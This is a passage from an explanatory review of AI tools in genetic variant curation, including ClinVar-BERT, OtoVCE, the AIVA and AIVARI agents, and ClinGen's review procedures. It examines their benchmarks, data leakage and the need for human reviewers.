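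Ranking articles does little harm if the curator eventually reads them all, but in practice curators stop at some point, and some tools provide a stopping point. *Smart Categories*, an abstract from an ACMG meeting, describes a language model that tags articles so that curators can start with the most important, and aims to provide cut-offs below which an article needs no review. If curators follow a cut-off, any evidence in the articles below it is treated as absent.

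Curators can test the decision to skip articles below a model's cut-off by reading a random sample of them. If they read 300 and find nothing relevant, the share of relevant articles below the cut-off is probably under 1%. Among 10,000 skipped articles, that could still mean up to 100 missed papers.

Tools that pick out variants to report for a patient have the same problem. In *AIVARI Agent* (2026), Kang, Kim and colleagues tested an agent on 300 clinical cases with 6,460 possible gene-disease pairings. Its sensitivity was 90.5%, but only 35.1% of the rows it proposed were correct. Reviewers can tolerate the wrong rows, which only take time to check. The negative predictive value of 93.3% is more worrying, because it means that about one in 15 of the groups the agent ruled out should have been kept.

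Developers' own figures need careful reading. Mamidi Health's *Benchmarking AIVA (Part 2)* reports a test of AIVA, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on 1,396 simulated patients. AIVA ranked the right gene first in 66.7% of cases, compared with 59.5% for LIRICAL and 28.4% for Exomiser, both established programs. However, AIVA's input included a disease identifier, which for a known disease comes close to naming the gene, and the post lists no such input for the other two programs.

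AIVA ranked the right gene in its top 20 in 94.4% of simulated cases, but even a random order would usually do that, because the simulated patients had only 14 candidate genes on average and never more than 28. The result therefore gives little support to the post's further argument that AIVA could cut an analyst's list from about 150 variants to 20 genes. The developers are still looking for clinics to test AIVA on real cases.

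### ClinVar-BERT

Laboratories that submit a classification to ClinVar often add a short written summary of the evidence. In *From Text to Translation*, Li, Li and colleagues trained a language model called ClinVar-BERT to read these summaries and find the uncertain variants that look closest to being pathogenic or benign. The model is small, and it labels text but does not write answers. The figures below come from the study's December 2024 preprint. The study was published in *Genome Medicine* on 19 May 2026, according to BWH Genetics' *Cassa Lab Publishes New AI Study in Genome Medicine* (2026).

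Many summaries end with a verdict, such as a sentence calling the variant disease-causing. A model trained on the full text could learn to find that sentence and ignore the rest. The researchers therefore trained a second model to sort sentences into descriptions, evidence and conclusions, and kept only the evidence. They also found that models picked up phrases each laboratory reuses, and adjusted the filter to remove more of them.

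Researchers tested ClinVar-BERT against experiments that measure the effects of thousands of variants at once, so that the test didn't rely on laboratories' opinions. The model sorted summaries of uncertain variants in five genes, none of which it had seen in training, into likely pathogenic, uncertain and likely benign groups. The researchers then compared how damaging the likely pathogenic and likely benign variants were in the experiments.

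| Gene | Uncertain entries | Gap between the outer groups' median damage scores | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP53 | 1,283 | 0.75 | Far below 0.001 |
| BRCA1 | 763 | 0.64 | Far below 0.001 |
| PTEN | 625 | 0.46 | Far below 0.001 |
| LDLR | 224 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| HRAS | 172 | 0.04 | 0.71 |

Li and colleagues report highly significant differences in all five genes, but the model they chose as ClinVar-BERT did not separate the groups in HRAS. LDLR is the cleanest test because its experiment was so recent that the laboratories' summaries almost certainly did not mention it. Summaries for the other genes may have cited the experiments' results, in which case the comparison partly measures whether the model can find the answer in the text. The gap between the groups in LDLR was about a third of the gap in BRCA1 and TP53.

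The results also depend on which groups one compares. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen damaging variant above a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. ClinVar-BERT reached 0.927 for variants that the experiments rated damaging against those with normal function, 0.804 for damaging against intermediate variants, and 0.547 for normal against intermediate. A revised abstract of *From Text to Translation* gives 0.927 for the comparison with uncertain variants, which does not match the preprint's table. When the model had to choose among all three groups, it was right 47.5% of the time. Always choosing the intermediate group would have been right about 45% of the time.

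These results are poor for a classifier but useful for ranking, since the variants at the two ends of the list do differ. If ClinVar-BERT wrongly ranks a variant at the top, the curator who reviews it loses an hour or two, but the classification doesn't change. A wrong evidence code, however, stays in the total and may move the variant into a class that doctors act on.

Another reason to keep the model's output out of the codes is that the summaries describe the same population data, predictions and patients that the curator is about to score. Giving points for ClinVar-BERT's opinion would count that evidence twice, as PP5 did. Li and colleagues say that they have not calibrated the model to measure strength of evidence and that it is suited to choosing variants for expert review. *ClinVar-BERT Prediction Lookup*, a public web page, shows the model's three probabilities beside the laboratory's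 classification and full comment, so a curator can read the text that the model ranked highly.

### Extracting evidence with quotations

The simplest way to catch invented patients is to have the model quote the text it relied on and give its location. An ordinary program can then search the article for the quotation and reject the finding if it is missing. For a table, the model should copy the column headings along with the row, because a row of numbers means little without them.

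A genuine quotation can still be about the wrong variant. In Murugan's test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both located the LDLR variant p.Asp482His in the row "D461H" of the first table, on page 312. The amino acid number matches after adding the 21 trimmed amino acids. The DNA change is harder to match, because the paper gives it as position 1443 and the modern name is c.1444G>C. Under today's numbering, position 1443 belongs to the neighbouring amino acid. Both models treated the two as the same change, and the expert curators agreed, but a reviewer would want to see that step written out.

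A model may also quote a paper accurately but misinterpret the quotation. Queen and colleagues found that models often misread results even when they chose the right code, and a text search can't detect that. It helps if the model reports its counts and its decision separately. For the MUTYH paper described earlier, Gemini listed the patients before applying the rule that excluded them, so a reviewer who disagreed with the rule could still use the list.

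### Proposing codes: OtoVCE

OtoVCE, the hearing loss tool by Ye and colleagues, goes further and proposes codes with strengths, but it limits what the language model may decide. It handles missense variants in four stages:

1. The program collects population frequencies, the scores of six prediction programs, facts about the protein and existing classifications. It also runs a protein language model, a network trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text, which predicts whether the variant is harmful and by what mechanism.
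2. A rule engine based on the hearing loss panel's specification turns these data into codes. It always gives the same answer for the same data.
3. If the variant is still uncertain, the program looks it up in a hand-made list of hearing loss assays. An exact match gives PS3 or BS3 directly. Otherwise it gathers articles and abstracts from five sources, and DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model from the end of 2024, proposes strengths for PS3, BS3 and PS4 and cites PubMed numbers.
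4. The program converts all the strengths to odds, multiplies them and reports one of the five classes.

The language model therefore never chooses a class and can influence only three codes. This division of labour is sensible, but some details depart from ClinGen's rules. When two experiments conflict, OtoVCE records both PS3 and BS3 and lets them partly cancel, whereas Brnich and colleagues tell curators to use the better-validated assay or neither. Ye and colleagues also added a rule, derived from PP4, that applies when the predicted mechanism fits how the disease is inherited. PP4 concerns a patient's illness, but this rule uses a software prediction, which PP3 already covers. Ye and colleagues argue that the cap on computational evidence limits the overlap.

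OtoVCE also skips the papers when the rules already give a probability of at least 99% or at most 10%. A variant that no rule applies to stays at the prior of 10%. If the 10% limit is applied as written, OtoVCE never looks for papers on such a variant, though a paper may be the only evidence.

Ye and colleagues tested the tool on four sets of variants with known classifications, each meant to rule out a different way of cheating.

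| Test variants | Number | What the set guards against | AUC | Pathogenic variants found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinVar entries last evaluated after 1 January 2024 | 1,885 | Variants the protein model saw in training | 0.997 | 93.6% |
| All ClinVar missense variants in the gene OTOF | 205 | Genes it saw in training | 0.993 | 66.4% |
| Deafness Variation Database, strong evidence only | 2,835 | The habits of ClinVar's submitters | 0.917 | 34.3% |
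| The protein model's own training variants, with its two rules switched off | 8,096 | Memorised labels | 0.976 | 72.5% |

The top score is a poor measure of how well DeepSeek-V3 reads papers, because the protein model alone reached an AUC of 0.993 on the same variants. The last set is a better test. On it, the rule engine alone scored 0.965, and adding the literature raised this to 0.976 and found 5.5 percentage points more of the pathogenic variants. Ye and colleagues call the gain modest and say it would not by itself justify a new framework. They see the main benefit as evidence strengths that come with citations a curator can check.

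### Telling the model how the gene causes disease

In their most interesting experiment, DeepSeek-V3 read the same articles twice for 1,930 uncertain variants, once with the protein model's predicted mechanism in the prompt and once without it. The possible mechanisms were loss of function, a dominant-negative effect and failure of the protein to reach its place in the cell.

When the prompt included a mechanism, DeepSeek-V3 cited 7.1 times as many articles per variant and reported numerical results 11.6 times as often as it did without one. It proposed PS3 at moderate strength or above 2.1 times as often, and PS4 8.8 times as often. All seven proposals of BS3 at that level came from prompts with a mechanism. Ye and colleagues tested the quality of the extra evidence by using the proposed strengths alone to separate pathogenic variants from benign ones. The AUC was 0.715 with the mechanism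 and 0.537 without.

The cue helped, and working out the mechanism is also the first step of ClinGen's own method for assessing experiments. But the jump in PS4 is odd, because PS4 counts patients, and the number of patients in an article does not depend on how the variant damages the protein. Either DeepSeek-V3 missed many patients before, or it applied PS4 too readily afterwards. Ye and colleagues suggest that the cue may direct the model to relevant passages or change how it applies the strength rules. The cue may also hint that the variant is harmful, since every mechanism offered is a harmful one. A third run with deliberately wrong mechanisms in the prompt would help distinguish these explanations. Ye and colleagues reversed the mechanism in the rule engine, which lowered the AUC by at most 0.030, but that does not test the effect of the prompt.

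Nobody compared DeepSeek-V3's individual evidence strengths with a curator's, which is the comparison that matters for a tool that proposes codes. The nearest evidence is for whole classifications. On the 50 test variants the panel had classified, OtoVCE's agreement with the panel over three classes had a kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.34 to 0.77. OtoVCE and the panel both gave a definite class to 27 variants and never contradicted each other on them. For each of the other 23, at least one of the two answered "uncertain".

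OtoVCE also checks its citations. All 3,185 PubMed numbers that DeepSeek-V3 cited belong to real articles, so none of the references were invented. The check does not establish that an article mentions the variant, or that the experiment had enough controls for the proposed strength. Ye and colleagues argue that the check also keeps out memorised verdicts, because the model can contribute only findings with a citation. But a model that has memorised a variant as pathogenic could still cite a real article and rate its evidence too highly. The 2024 cut-off date does not prevent this, because it applies to the protein model's training and not to DeepSeek-V3's.

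OtoVCE's final class differed from the database's label for 47 of the 4,925 variants in the first three sets. For 26 of them, at least three-quarters of the prediction programs agreed with OtoVCE, and Ye and colleagues suspect that the label is wrong. For another 14, at most a third of the programs agreed, and they think the tool overstated the evidence. They also looked up nine variants where the programs unanimously supported the tool against the label. ClinVar agreed with the tool on three, contradicted it on three and had no entry for the other three. The three that ClinVar contradicted were changes in COL11A1 and MYH9 that all the programs rated about as damaging as possible, so even unanimous programs can be wrong. Ye and colleagues propose requiring at least one piece of evidence from outside the software in regions like these, which any laboratory could do.

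The tool may be most useful for ranking variants. The rules left 2,389 test variants uncertain. Of these, 211 were one supporting code short of likely pathogenic, and the databases listed 207 of those as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Looking for one more piece of evidence on such variants would be worth a laboratory's time, though the success rate would probably be lower than in the test, because every test variant already had enough evidence for somebody to have classified it.

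### Codes that nobody reviews

Some developers want to remove the reviewer. Science Translational Medicine's *AI-CURA, an automated LLM workflow for high-accuracy genetic variant classification* presents fully automated classification as "performing on par with human experts". The significance of that claim depends on which experts and which measure of agreement the developers used. Even if the workflow matches experts, laboratories that use it could all make the same mistakes. A laboratory that removes the reviewer needs a standing audit in which curators recode a random sample of variants without seeing the automatic result.

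In a 2026 commentary, Shah and other ClinGen developers describe a more limited role for AI. They write that AI tools and agents increasingly support variant classification, and they present ClinGen's data services as a foundation for them. With the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, they have indexed mentions of variants in 48,457 open-access articles, so that a retrieval tool can find passages about a variant whichever of its names an article uses. Tools can also store their results in ClinGen's system. Shah and colleagues treat partly autonomous agents as a future extension.

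Adding up the codes is a separate, final step. The panels' experts curate the evidence in the Variant Curation Interface, while ClinGen's Pathogenicity Calculator, which outside laboratories can use, adds up the codes and gives a provisional result. The commentary names no expert panel that routinely uses a language model. It was written by the people who build the software and does not set policy for the panels.

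ClinGen's panels have reason to be cautious about using models, because the FDA relied on procedures with at least two human reviewers when it recognized ClinGen's classifications. A model can easily draft evidence for a biocurator within those procedures, but it can't replace one of the reviewers.

### A review record for one proposed code

The invented record below continues the example of p.Gly134Arg, the kidney disease variant with a patient who appeared in two papers. After the curator removed the duplicate, the variant had 4 points. A model has now read a paper on the enzyme's activity and proposed PS3.

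| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Variant and rules | c.400G>A (p.Gly134Arg), recessive kidney disease. 2015 codes with ClinGen's general method for experiments, as the gene has no panel specification |
| Variant match | The paper calls it G113R, because its numbering leaves out 21 amino acids that the cell trims off. The DNA change in the methods section matches c.400G>A |
| Quotation | "G113R retained 9% of wild-type activity" |
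| Location | Results, page 5, and the sixth row of the second table. The text search found the sentence |
| Controls | Normal enzyme, inactive enzyme and four repeats. Four pathogenic and three benign variants in the supplement, all read correctly. The curator confirmed that none of the seven classifications relies on an experiment |
| Rule applied | OddsPath = 3.0, which is above 2.1 and below 4.3 |
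| Model's proposal | PS3, strong by default |
| Reviewer's decision | Accept the code and its direction, and lower the strength to PS3_Supporting |
| Effect on the total | 4 + 1 = 5 points, uncertain. The model's strength would have given 4 + 4 = 8, likely pathogenic |
| Sign-off | Curator's name and date, model version, prompt version |

The quotation is accurate and the variant is the right one, so a reviewer who checked only those two items would have approved a likely pathogenic result. The error appears in the rows on controls and on the rule, which the model could not have filled in from the quoted sentence. The manual for ClinGen's software lists the statuses "in progress", "provisional", "approved" and "published", and a model's proposal can stay in one of the first two until the experts have voted.

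The laboratory should keep the model's original proposal even after a curator changes it. A few hundred of these records will show how often curators lower a strength, for which codes and by how many points, on the laboratory's own genes. The laboratory can also use them to test the model again when the supplier changes it. Curators who see a proposal first may lean towards it, so the laboratory should have someone code a share of the papers without seeing the model's answer. It can then compare how those codes differ from the model's proposals with how curators change the proposals they see.
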